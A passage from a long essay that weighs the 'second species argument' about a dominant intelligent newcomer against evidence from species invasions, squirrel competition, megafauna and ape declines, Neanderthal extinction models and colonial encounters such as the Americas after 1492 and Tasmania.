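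So the absence of extinctions a century or two after an invasion is weak evidence of stable coexistence. But an extinction debt is hard to verify, because someone who predicts extinction in 500 years can always say it is too early to judge. The better check is to use the invasion test and see whether small populations of the native species grow back where the invader is common. Critics of Sax also told The New York Times that invasions hit species already under other stress. A native species that could survive either an invader or the loss of half its habitat might not survive both.

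### Red squirrels, grey squirrels and a virus

Squirrels in Britain show how disease can change the result of competition. Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels there in 1876. Greys have since replaced native red squirrels in most of England and Wales and now outnumber reds in Britain by roughly nine to one.

The replacement of red squirrels by grey squirrels in Britain was long a standard example of competitive exclusion. Greys are heavier than reds, live at higher densities in broadleaved woods and digest acorns better. But many greys carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but kills most of the red squirrels it infects. Daniel Tompkins, Andrew White and Michael Boots (2003) modelled the spread of greys through Norfolk and could match how fast the reds disappeared only when they included the virus as well as competition. Steven Rushton and colleagues (2006)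 estimated that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried squirrelpox than where they did not.

Competition alone would probably have been enough for grey squirrels to replace reds eventually. In northern Italy, greys have replaced reds without squirrelpox, because young reds survive less well where greys are common. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the virus increases α, the competitive effect of each grey on the reds, because greys also reduce the reds' numbers by infecting them. This speeds up exclusion and could cause it in woods where the two species might otherwise have coexisted.

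Large conifer forests have helped red squirrels because greys prefer the bigger seeds of broadleaved trees. In Ireland and Scotland, reds have also returned to some woods as the pine marten, a native predator, has recovered. The marten eats both species but reduces greys far more, perhaps because greys did not evolve alongside it. Reds benefit from this even though they are still the weaker competitor.

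### Humans as the newcomer

Humans are the only example of a newcomer that dominated through intelligence, and their record is much worse than the average invader's. Fifty thousand years ago, the continents had more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals weighing over 44 kilograms. By 10,000 years ago, at least 97 of them were gone, according to *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, 2004). Australia lost 88 per cent of its large genera and South America 83 per cent, but Africa lost only 18 per cent.

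Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to people and how much to the changing climate. Barnosky and colleagues concluded that humans contributed on some continents and that in the north people and climate acted together. The low losses in Africa fit a human role, because African animals had lived alongside human hunters for long enough to learn or evolve to avoid them, while animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters for the first time. In South America, the extinct animals included some of northern descent, such as horses, so the groups that had done well in the earlier exchange fared no better than the natives when people arrived.

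People did this damage mainly as predators. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could have reduced a species' numbers by killing slightly more animals each year than were born. This could have happened even if the hunters did not eat the same food as their prey or notice the decline.

Whales are a clearer example, because the causes are not in dispute. People and whales compete for very little, but people hunted whales for oil and meat, and steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch even the fastest species. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) reports that marine mammals weighed about 130 million tonnes in total in 1850 and weigh about 40 million today, mostly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. Most countries stopped commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, but the animals have recovered only a little.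 A dominant species can therefore endanger another that it barely competes with, if it has a use for the other's body.

On land, habitat conversion has done more of the harm. According to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, livestock alone occupy over a quarter of the world's land, and researchers attribute biodiversity loss mainly to land-use change and other human impacts. Hunting adds to the loss. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) compared the mammals that 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil could once have supported with those that live there now. The average weight of mammals at a site had fallen from 390 to 90 kilograms, and the largest species had suffered most.

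Biologists usually list habitat loss separately from competition. In the equations, though, a farmer who ploughs a meadow is competing with its animals for land, water and sunlight, and the animals' losses count towards α. The low count of extinctions by competition comes mostly from plants and animals that cannot fell a forest or drain a lake, so it is poor evidence about a newcomer that can.

### What the great apes have left

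The apes are humanity's closest living relatives and the subject of the gorilla problem. The population estimates below come from assessments by the International Union for Conservation of Nature and from field surveys. Several are about a decade old, and most of these populations have probably fallen since.

| Ape | Approximate number in the wild |
|---|---|
| Western gorilla | 360,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 8,000, of which just over 1,000 are mountain gorillas |
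| Chimpanzee | 170,000 to 300,000 |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 100,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 14,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | fewer than 800 |

Altogether, there are roughly 10,000 people for every wild ape. All seven species are endangered or critically endangered, but none has yet died out.

The apes' main losses have come from farming, logging, hunting for meat and, in central Africa, the Ebola virus. Hardly anyone set out to exterminate them, and people don't want the leaves and stems that gorillas eat. Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. The population declined at the highest rate where people had cleared the forest, but more orangutans disappeared from areas that were still forested, which suggests that killing was a large part of the cause.

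This is roughly what the second species argument predicts, although apes are more vulnerable than some animals. A gorilla typically has one infant every four or five years, so even light hunting can outpace births. Humans also breed slowly and, like gorillas, would take a long time to recover from losses.

### The weight of all mammals

Species counts don't show how abundant the surviving species are, so ecologists also compare biomass, the total weight of all the animals in a group. Humans make up 36 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Without whales and other marine mammals, the wild share is about 2 per cent. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute estimate that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million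 tonnes to 60 million since 1850, while that of humans and domestic animals has grown to about 1.1 billion tonnes.

Some 100,000 years ago, all land mammals together weighed about 120 million tonnes, and the total has since grown about ninefold. Our World in Data attributes the growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land. Humans greatly increased the food supply, but nearly all of the gain went to themselves and their animals, while wild mammals lost about 85 per cent of their biomass. The bottom row of the island table shows the same pattern.

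The figures for wild animals are rough. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, while their critics' method gave 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon and colleagues defended their method in *Reply to Santini et al.* (2024). Estimates for prehistory are even less reliable, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for ignoring the uncertainty. But even if wild land mammals weighed three times as much as Greenspoon and colleagues think, all wild mammals together would still make up less than a tenth of the total.

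### Which species last, and on what terms

The animals that have done best beside humans are those that people can use. Cattle make up 38 per cent of mammal biomass, and the world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. But people decide where these animals live, which of them breed and usually when they die. Most chickens raised for meat die before they are two months old. The usefulness of domestic animals did not protect their wild relatives. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627, when cattle were already common across much of the world.

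Other animals do well because people accidentally feed or shelter them. Rats and pigeons live on waste and spilled grain. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* notes that white-tailed deer, which have the highest biomass of any wild land mammal, browse on farms and in suburbs, and that wild boar have benefited from the loss of wolves. These species are much more independent than cattle, but people kill them whenever they become a nuisance, so it helps to breed fast and eat almost anything.

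Some species survive because people have little use for them or their habitats. Deep-sea fish weigh about a thousand times as much as all birds, but people catch few of them because they are hard to reach. This protects a species only as long as technology and demand stay the same. The fastest whales lost this protection within a few decades.

The remaining large animals increasingly depend on deliberate human restraint. In the Caatinga, the sites with the most mammals are in protected areas. Mountain gorillas have increased from a low of a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because rangers remove snares, vets treat injured animals and tourists pay to see them. The gorillas meet ecologists' test for coexistence, since their numbers grew when they were rare. But they live in two small patches of forest with farms up to the edge, and people alone set the boundaries that limit how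 many gorillas can live there.

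## Why is only one human species left?

The closest precedents for a second intelligent species are the other kinds of human, all of which are extinct. In 1950, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that two human species had never existed at the same time. Modern people live in rainforest, desert and Arctic tundra without splitting into separate species, and Mayr reasoned that an animal filling every niche open to its kind leaves no room for a close relative.

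In 1971, the anthropologist Milford Wolpoff used competitive exclusion to argue for the single-species hypothesis, which holds that wherever two hominin species met, one would exclude the other. Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. He thought they survive mainly through culture, meaning tools and the skills that the old teach the young. Culture lets them eat almost any food, whereas a finch's beak suits it to certain seeds, so any two hominin species would have nearly the same very broad niche. If the hypothesis were right, any two toolmaking species would be unlikely to coexist, because their shared ability would give them the same needs.

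### Two skulls and some footprints

The hypothesis implied that fossils of the same age from two hominin species should never be found in the same place. African sites had yielded both heavy-jawed and light-jawed hominins, but Wolpoff could treat them as a single variable species, perhaps with males much larger than females.

Richard Leakey and Alan Walker refuted Wolpoff's single-species hypothesis in 1976 with two skulls, more than 1.5 million years old, from the same deposits east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. One was *Homo erectus*, with a fairly small face and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres. The other was *Paranthropus boisei*, with enormous cheek teeth, a bony crest that anchored its chewing muscles and a brain of about 500 cubic centimetres. In living great apes, the sex with the bigger jaws also has the bigger brain on average, so these two could hardly be male and female of one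 species, and Wolpoff gave up the hypothesis.

Skulls from the same deposits can still be thousands of years apart in age. Kevin Hatala and colleagues (2024) got a much narrower time range from footprints left on a muddy lakeshore in the same region about 1.5 million years ago. One walker left a line of rather flat prints, while others nearby left prints with a high arch, like those of modern people. Hatala's team attributed the flat prints to *P. boisei* and the arched ones to *H. erectus*, and concluded that both had crossed the mud within hours or days of each other. They identified the species from the shape of the prints, since there were no bones with them.

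The two species lived in the same region for more than half a million years, perhaps because they ate different foods. Chemical traces in their tooth enamel indicate that *P. boisei* ate mostly grasses or sedges, while early *Homo* had a more mixed diet, so they were not complete competitors in Hardin's sense. The skulls disproved Wolpoff's claim about hominins in general. But nobody knows how much *P. boisei* relied on tools, so its coexistence with early *Homo* doesn't show whether two species that both live by culture can last side by side.

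### The other humans of the last 100,000 years

Better candidates lived much more recently.

| Hominin | Where it lived | Latest traces | Overlap with modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia, as far as Siberia | about 40,000 years ago | several thousand years in Europe, probably much longer in the Levant |
| Denisovans | Siberia, Tibet and elsewhere in eastern Asia | between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago | certain from DNA, length unknown |
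| *Homo floresiensis* | the Indonesian island of Flores | about 50,000 years ago (tools) | none shown |
| *Homo luzonensis* | the Philippine island of Luzon | 50,000 years ago or earlier | none shown |

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) includes *Homo erectus* among the hominins of the last ice age, though the latest well-dated fossils of that species, from Java, are slightly more than 100,000 years old.

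Denisovans are known mostly from DNA. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia, and nobody knew what their skulls looked like until 2025, when researchers recovered Denisovan proteins and DNA from a skull found at Harbin in north-eastern China. Neanderthals and Denisovans coexisted for several hundred thousand years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. As far as the few fossils show, they lived mostly in different regions, and they interbred where their ranges met. A bone fragment from Denisova Cave, about 90,000 years old, came from a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

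### When Neanderthals and modern humans met

Neanderthals are by far the best-studied case. Modern humans had reached the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, and Kolodny and Feldman think it plausible that their range overlapped with the Neanderthals' there for tens of thousands of years (*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, 2017). Archaeologists cannot tell the two groups' tools from that period apart. In 2025, excavators at Tinshemet Cave in Israel reported that people there had made the same kinds of tools as other human groups in the region, and had buried their dead and used red ochre in the same ways.

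In Europe the overlap was shorter. A group of modern humans may have lived briefly in southern France about 54,000 years ago, and others had reached Germany by about 47,000 to 45,000 years ago. Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, according to Amadei, Lin and Fattorini's *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), which gives an overlap of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 years. Many older papers give 10,000 to 15,000 years, partly because traces of younger carbon make very old bones look younger than they are. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) reports that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, in areas modern humans had not yet settled, but other researchers dispute dates that late.

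Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred during the same period. Harris and Nielsen (2017), in *Q&A*, dated the interbreeding to around 50,000 years ago. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) compared ancient and modern genomes and concluded that most of it took place between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Harris and Nielsen put the Neanderthal share of DNA in most people outside Africa at 2 to 3 per cent, but more recent estimates tend to be between 1 and 2 per cent.

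### Did they need the same things?

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) applied a method ecologists use for animal species to Neanderthals and modern humans. It used a computer model to estimate the conditions in which each population lived, based on the locations of well-dated archaeological sites and simulated climates for three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The two populations' niches overlapped broadly in the first two periods. In the third, the climate became milder, which should have opened more land to Neanderthals, but their range shrank to the Mediterranean while modern humans spread. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition had pushed the Neanderthals out.

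The reasoning is good, but Banks and colleagues had only five Neanderthal sites from the last period, too few to show that the earlier niche predicted the later one better than chance. The period begins 38,600 years ago, and current dating suggests that Neanderthals had disappeared from most or all of Europe by then. If the dates for those five sites are too young, the apparent retreat may have happened earlier, under a different climate.

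Diet gives a more direct measure of overlap. The ratio of heavy to light nitrogen in bone rises by about 3 to 5 parts per thousand with each step up the food chain, so old bones preserve a rough record of diet. In *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011) gathered nitrogen and carbon measurements from 599 human and animal specimens and calculated which mixtures of three food sources could have produced the human values. By this estimate, Neanderthals and modern humans of the same period had broadly similar diets, while later modern humans ate differently. However, only one modern human from that period was available for south-western Europe.

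Two species can eat the same food without one excluding the other if the food is plentiful. Food scarcity seems to have varied by region. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) compared the length of the overlap with estimates of how many plant-eating animals each region could support. Neanderthals lasted longer beside modern humans where the land was productive. Where it was poor, they disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon after. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the two were competing for game.

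Climate alone is a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) found that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk by the time they died out, but they had survived when it was about as small 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) describes suitable territory holding steady or growing while the population fell. The two reconstructions differ on the trend, but in both, Neanderthals had lived through comparable conditions before.

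### Winning with better tools

Even if modern humans had an advantage, they arrived in small groups in places where other people already lived. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) tested whether such a group could still displace a larger resident population. They added a level of culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations and let it interact with population size. In their model, a more advanced culture can support more people, and more people can maintain a more advanced culture. This feedback allowed the smaller population to displace the larger one, but only if its cultural lead was big enough.

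The model assumes the cultural gap that many archaeologists believe in, so it can't be evidence for the gap. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists dispute that the gap existed. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016), a report on the work, adds that it is unclear why Neanderthals didn't copy the better tools. Some archaeologists think they did, and point to late Neanderthal sites in France with a new style of stone blade. Banks and colleagues reply that this style is almost certainly older than the modern human industry from which the Neanderthals would have copied it.

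Kolodny and Feldman suspect that the argument from culture has cause and effect reversed. Art and complex tools became much more common in Europe around the time of the replacement. Modern humans also spread to Siberia, East Asia and Australia, but art and complex tools did not appear there until 10,000 to 20,000 years later. If together they had driven the expansion, they should have spread with it. Contact between two populations with different habits may have set off the burst of invention.

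Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spreading across the ancient world as its climate and vegetation changed, and compared possible causes of extinction by varying the strength of competition, interbreeding and climate shocks. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but the Neanderthals died out realistically only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. According to his institute's account, published in Popular Archaeology as *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, only competition can explain such a rapid disappearance.

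### Losing by chance

Kolodny and Feldman built a model in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans are better at anything. The model divides Europe into a fixed number of territories, each with one band of people. At every step, one band chosen at random dies out, and an offshoot of another randomly chosen band takes its territory. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa, where everyone is a modern human.

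Neanderthals always die out eventually. Modern humans can disappear from Europe repeatedly because more will migrate there, but once no Neanderthal bands are left, there is nowhere for new ones to come from. Even a little migration is enough to cause this, although the process takes longer.

Kolodny and Feldman also allowed migration in both directions. This gave the larger population an advantage out of proportion to its size, because it sent out more migrants and each one had a better chance of taking over the smaller region. With ten times as many bands as Neanderthals, modern humans were nearly a hundred times as likely to be the survivors.

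Whether chance could have worked fast enough depends on how often territories changed hands. For a Europe of 5,000 people in bands of 50, with an overlap of 12,000 years, Kolodny and Feldman could rule out pure chance only if a typical territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. With an overlap of 6,000 years, the threshold would be once in about 250 years. Chance would then require more frequent turnover, but that rate is still within the range that anthropologists have recorded for traditional societies.

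The steady advance of modern humans through Europe does not by itself show that they were superior competitors, because many of the random runs looked the same in their final stretch. In some runs, modern humans became fairly common and then declined, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. The real record contains similar setbacks. Early modern humans in the Levant seem to have died out or withdrawn, and the group that reached Germany about 45,000 years ago left no detectable descendants among living people.

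Hardin's principle relies on one competitor always being slightly better. This model shows that even exactly equal competitors can't share the same territories forever in a small population, because luck eventually removes one of them. The two species still compete in the ecologists' sense, since neither can use a territory the other holds.

### Too few to last

Neanderthals had long been rare. Estimates of their total number run from 5,000 to 70,000, and genetic evidence indicates that they lived in small, isolated groups. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans, with software that conservationists use for endangered animals. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and followed populations of 50 to 5,000 people for up to 10,000 years.

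Inbreeding by itself threatened only the populations of 50, though some Neanderthals were certainly inbred. The parents of a girl from the Altai mountains in Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (Ríos, Kivell and colleagues, 2019) reports 17 inborn abnormalities in the bones of 13 related Neanderthals. At least four of the 13 had a cleft in the topmost neck bone, which at most a few per cent of people have today. But such clefts usually cause no symptoms, and other Neanderthals were no more inbred than some small human populations are now.

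A stronger threat came from what ecologists call the Allee effect, a fall in births per head when a population becomes sparse. People in a thin population may struggle to find a mate, or enough helpers to hunt and raise children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled it like this:

share of women giving birth in a year = p₀ × N / (N + A)

Here p₀ is the share in a large population, set at one third, N is the population size and A is the strength of the effect. With 1,000 people and an A of 301, the share falls from a third to about a quarter, so the average gap between births grows from three years to four. That was enough to wipe out all ten simulated populations. Average gaps among hunter-gatherers today range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so nobody living through the change would have seen it as a catastrophe.

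Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, got a similar result from a much larger starting population of 70,000. They changed only the fertility of the youngest mothers. Lowering it by 2.7 per cent raised the probability of extinction from 26 to 53 per cent, and extinction, when it happened, took about 11,000 years on average. Lowering it by 8 per cent raised the probability to 93 per cent and cut the time to less than 5,000 years. They counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, a threshold that some estimates of the real population barely exceed. A rival that made food slightly harder to get could presumably have caused a drop in fertility of that size without either species noticing.

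The timing is a problem for explanations that leave out modern humans. Neanderthals had been few for some 350,000 years and then disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive by luck for a very long time and then die out by chance. They add that modern humans who settled between Neanderthal groups would have cut them off from one another, even without taking their food. The isolation idea is plausible, but it makes modern humans a cause again, and the effect of isolation would count towards α in the equations.

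### Why such different models all fit

All of these models produce the extinction, so that result can't show which one is right. They all have to match the same few facts: Neanderthals were rare, modern humans came, and within several thousand years only modern humans were left. Each model also contains at least one quantity that nobody can measure for people who lived 40,000 years ago, such as the size of the cultural lead, how often territories changed hands or how steeply births fell in a sparse population. Researchers can vary that quantity widely and see which values lead to extinction in the available time. This can show that a cause would have been sufficient, but not that it was the actual cause.

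The explanations also answer somewhat different questions. Small numbers explain why Neanderthals were vulnerable, the arrival of modern humans explains why they disappeared when they did, and the large African population explains why the replacement went in one direction. Any advantage in hunting or toolmaking would have added to these effects. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021) reports that specialists broadly agree that demography was the main factor but are deeply divided over competition. Some of that division may be over what the word "competition" means, because modern humans also take up space that Neanderthals needed in the demographic models that include them.

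There is fairly good evidence that modern humans took land and game that Neanderthals depended on, but much weaker evidence that modern humans were individually cleverer. Neanderthals may have died out because there were fewer of them, though proponents of the second species argument often use them as an example of what happens to the less intelligent species.

### A simulation that ancient DNA overturned

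*Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (Currat and Excoffier, 2004) is a reason to be cautious about trusting any of these simulations. Currat and Excoffier wanted to know how often modern humans and Neanderthals had interbred. Their evidence was mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes that people inherit only from their mothers. Researchers had examined it in more than 4,000 living Europeans and found no Neanderthal version.

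Currat and Excoffier simulated modern humans spreading through a Europe divided into small territories, and traced present-day genes backward to see how many came from Neanderthals. Even rare interbreeding had a large effect, because the first few families in each new territory passed their genes on to everyone who came after. In their main scenario, one successful mating for every ten territories would have made 38 per cent of today's mitochondrial lineages Neanderthal. Since the actual figure was zero, they concluded that there had been at most 120 such matings in more than 12,000 years. They inferred that Neanderthal women and modern men were almost completely unable to have fertile children together.

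Six years later, Svante Pääbo and his colleagues published a draft of the Neanderthal nuclear genome, which showed clear signs of interbreeding. Currat and Excoffier had put the Neanderthal contribution at less than 0.1 per cent, roughly twenty times too low. Their model accounted carefully for geography and population growth, but it relied on mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. A child with a Neanderthal father and a modern human mother therefore carries no Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, and a Neanderthal woman who had only sons passed none to her grandchildren.

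### Extinction or absorption?

Harris and Nielsen suggest that Neanderthals may have merged into the larger modern human population rather than died out. The two groups interbred, and a man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. Harris and Nielsen estimate that Neanderthals may once have contributed about 10 per cent of the human gene pool. Modern humans outnumbered them by about ten to one, so complete mixing would have produced about that share. Natural selection then removed most of the Neanderthal contribution, because long inbreeding had burdened Neanderthals with harmful mutations.

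Amadei and colleagues worked out how long this would take. In their model, modern humans join Neanderthal groups in occasional small waves, and each wave replaces a fraction χ of the group. After j waves, the Neanderthal share of the genes is

(1 − χ)ʲ.

If each wave replaces one person in fifteen and a wave comes every 150 years, 99 per cent of people will carry only the modern human version of a given gene after about 77 waves, or some 11,500 years. This can happen without anyone being superior or going hungry.

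The DNA of the last Neanderthals doesn't fit the absorption model well. If their groups had been gaining modern human ancestry for thousands of years, late Neanderthals should have a lot of it. An individual from Vindija in Croatia, who lived shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared, had only about 2 per cent, less than the Altai Neanderthal from some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was uneven and that anyone we can still recognise as a Neanderthal at that date must have come from an isolated group. That could be true, but it makes the model hard to disprove, since any Neanderthal with little modern ancestry can count as an exception. Some absorption certainly happened, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the Neanderthals disappeared.

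### One newcomer, several disappearances

Most species die out eventually, so the loss of the other humans doesn't necessarily mean that coexistence was impossible, but it is suspicious that several disappeared in such a short time. A mammal species typically lasts around a million years, so perhaps one in twenty would disappear in any 50,000-year period. In roughly that time, Neanderthals, Denisovans and probably at least one of the island species all died out, as modern humans spread across the same regions.

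These cases aren't independent, though, because the newcomer was *Homo sapiens* each time. They are better evidence about our species than about intelligent species in general. Neanderthals and Denisovans, who also made tools and hunted large animals, show that two such populations could both persist for hundreds of thousands of years when they were sparse and mostly lived apart. Their coexistence ended when *Homo sapiens* spread into the ranges of both.

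The longer overlaps are also weaker evidence for lasting coexistence than they seem. In Vaesen and colleagues' simulations, a healthy population grew by less than 1 per cent a year. At such slow growth rates, one species could have taken several thousand years to displace another. A newcomer that multiplied faster could do so within a few human generations.

If humans could not have children with a rival, they would also lose the only way that part of the Neanderthals survived. Neanderthal DNA persists because some Neanderthal children grew up among modern humans and had children of their own, which required no plan or agreement between the two populations. The merger that Altman preferred would require someone to invent a substitute for interbreeding, and both sides would have to want it.

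## What happened when human societies of unequal power met?

Historians know far more about meetings between human societies than archaeologists know about the last Neanderthals. Both sides in these meetings could plan, bargain, make threats and copy each other's tools, so the meetings are the best available evidence of how intelligent parties behave when one is much stronger.

But these cases can be misleading about how two species would meet, because both sides were always human. They could have children together, so a losing people could survive partly through absorption. They caught each other's diseases, which in the Americas killed far more people than any army. The conquered could also work for their conquerors, who therefore had a reason to keep them alive and often to enslave them.

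The stronger side's advantage came from tools, numbers and resistance to disease, not better minds. Māori who bought muskets were soon fighting wars with them. The second species argument assumes that superior cognition leads to dominance, but these cases can't test that assumption because they only show how people used superior power once they had it.

### Colonial killing as natural history

Many nineteenth-century writers, including Charles Darwin, described the disappearance of colonised peoples as a natural process. In *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), Darwin wrote that extinction "follows chiefly from the competition of tribe with tribe, and race with race", and predicted that within a few centuries the "civilised races" would almost certainly "exterminate and replace" the "savage races". A post on the blog Evolving Thoughts replies that the prediction comes from a passage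 about classification, in which Darwin was explaining the gaps between living forms and expected extinctions to widen the gap between humans and apes. That is a fair account of the context, but Darwin still treated extermination as a natural event to be forecast.

Te Ara's *European ideas about Māori*, an entry in New Zealand's online encyclopedia, argues that social Darwinists misread Darwin's theory about competition within groups as one about conflict between races. This defends *On the Origin of Species* better than it defends *The Descent of Man*, where Darwin himself wrote of conflict between races. Tony Barta, a historian at La Trobe University, thinks Darwin saw the economics and politics of colonial violence unusually clearly, but confused matters by fitting colonialism into an evolutionary history of civilisation. Patrick Brantlinger's *Dark Vanishings* (2003) describes a huge literature,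 beginning in the late 1700s, on the "doom" of "primitive races", and treats it as a branch of imperialism and racism. Calling a people doomed implied that nobody in particular was to blame for its end.

Competition theory doesn't support that excuse. It predicts what will happen to two populations at given values of α and K, but colonists and their governments could change both values through their decisions about where the sheep would graze and whether to punish a massacre.

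### Foragers beside farmers

Farmers from the south-east reached central Europe in about 5500 BC, and archaeologists generally believed that the local foragers disappeared soon afterwards. Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013), in *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, tested this by reading mitochondrial DNA and measuring chemical traces of diet in the bones and teeth of 29 people from a burial cave at Hagen in western Germany. Some had died long before farming arrived, and the rest between about 4000 and 2900 BC.

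The later people fell into two groups. One ate grazing animals, most likely livestock, and the other ate a lot of freshwater fish. All nine fish-eaters had maternal lineages typical of the earlier foragers, but only three of the eleven farmers with readable DNA did. Foragers were apparently still living near farmers and using the same cave for their dead some 2,000 years after farming arrived.

Diet may have made this possible. The early foragers at the cave had lived on land animals and plants, but the later ones lived largely on food from the river, which the farmers hardly used, so the two groups' needs would have overlapped less. But the later foragers lived about 5,000 years after the early ones, so the farmers may not have caused the change. Marriage customs probably also kept the groups apart. Forager women seem to have joined the farmers, but Bollongino and colleagues found no sign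 of farming women joining the foragers. In an interview that the Aegeus Society excerpted, Bollongino said nobody knows which side set the boundary, or whether both did.

The two groups interbred more than mitochondrial DNA first suggested. This DNA, which also misled Currat and Excoffier about Neanderthals, traces only the maternal line. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) later sequenced whole genomes from the cave and found mixed ancestry in both groups. About a quarter of the ancestry of the fish-eater they tested came from farmers.

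Foraging lasted in central Europe until about 5,000 years ago, according to a 2013 release from University College London. The foragers overlapped with farmers for two thousand years, the longest overlap among the cases in this section, but were eventually absorbed. Their genes are still common there, but no separate forager people remains. The farmers then met herders from the eastern steppe, to whom Wolfgang Haak and colleagues (2015) traced about three quarters of the ancestry of a group living in Germany around 2500 BC.

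### The Americas after 1492

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 published regional estimates to estimate that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, with a likely range of 45 to 78 million. By about 1600, some 6 million Indigenous people were left, a fall of 90 per cent. The team's summary for the World Economic Forum, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), puts the loss at around a tenth of the world's population at the time.

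These numbers are uncertain. Other well-known estimates for 1492 run from about 40 to 112 million, and Koch and colleagues gave every published estimate equal weight without judging its quality. But a loss of around 90 per cent also fits the best-studied regions. In the Inca heartland, the population fell from about 9 million to 670,000 by 1620.

No single epidemic would have done this. The first smallpox outbreak in Mexico, in 1520, killed perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the people there. At least eight major diseases arrived in turn, and if each killed 30 per cent of those still alive, the surviving share would be

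(1 − 0.3)⁸ ≈ 0.06.

This leaves out births, and populations usually grow back after an epidemic. Koch and colleagues say these populations did not because war, slavery and forced relocation continued between outbreaks, crops failed when too few healthy people were left to tend them, and births fell. There is no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics worse, though researchers have suggested that Indigenous Americans were genetically more vulnerable.

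Matthew Liebmann and colleagues (2016) estimated from ruined villages that the population of the Jemez province in New Mexico fell by 87 per cent. They found that this happened nearly a century after the first Spaniards came, when missionaries had settled in the province. This timing suggests that colonial rule mattered as much there as first contact.

Spain wanted silver, crops and tribute, and needed workers to produce them. The crown granted colonists the right to the labour of particular communities. This system began on Hispaniola, where it did not keep the workers alive. A colonist who expected to go home rich gained more from working people hard than from keeping them alive for his successors. As the workers died, the colonists imported enslaved Africans. Mexico and Peru had much larger populations to begin with, and millions of descendants still speak Indigenous languages. Many communities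 there kept their own councils and some farmland, and from 1592 a special court in Mexico City heard their complaints against Spaniards.

### Tasmania and the sheep

British colonists landed in Tasmania in 1803. Relli (2025), in *Colonialism in Tasmania, Australia (What You Should Know)*, puts the Aboriginal population then at 6,000 to 8,000, though Darwin collected guesses as high as 20,000. By about 1818 the population had fallen below 2,000, according to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*. Meanwhile, the number of colonists grew from fewer than 3,000 to about 23,500 in 1830, and they moved nearly a million sheep onto the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo.

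Tasmania comes closest of these cases to competition for a single resource, because the same grass could feed sheep or kangaroos. The colonists also had little need for Aboriginal labour, since Britain was sending them convicts.

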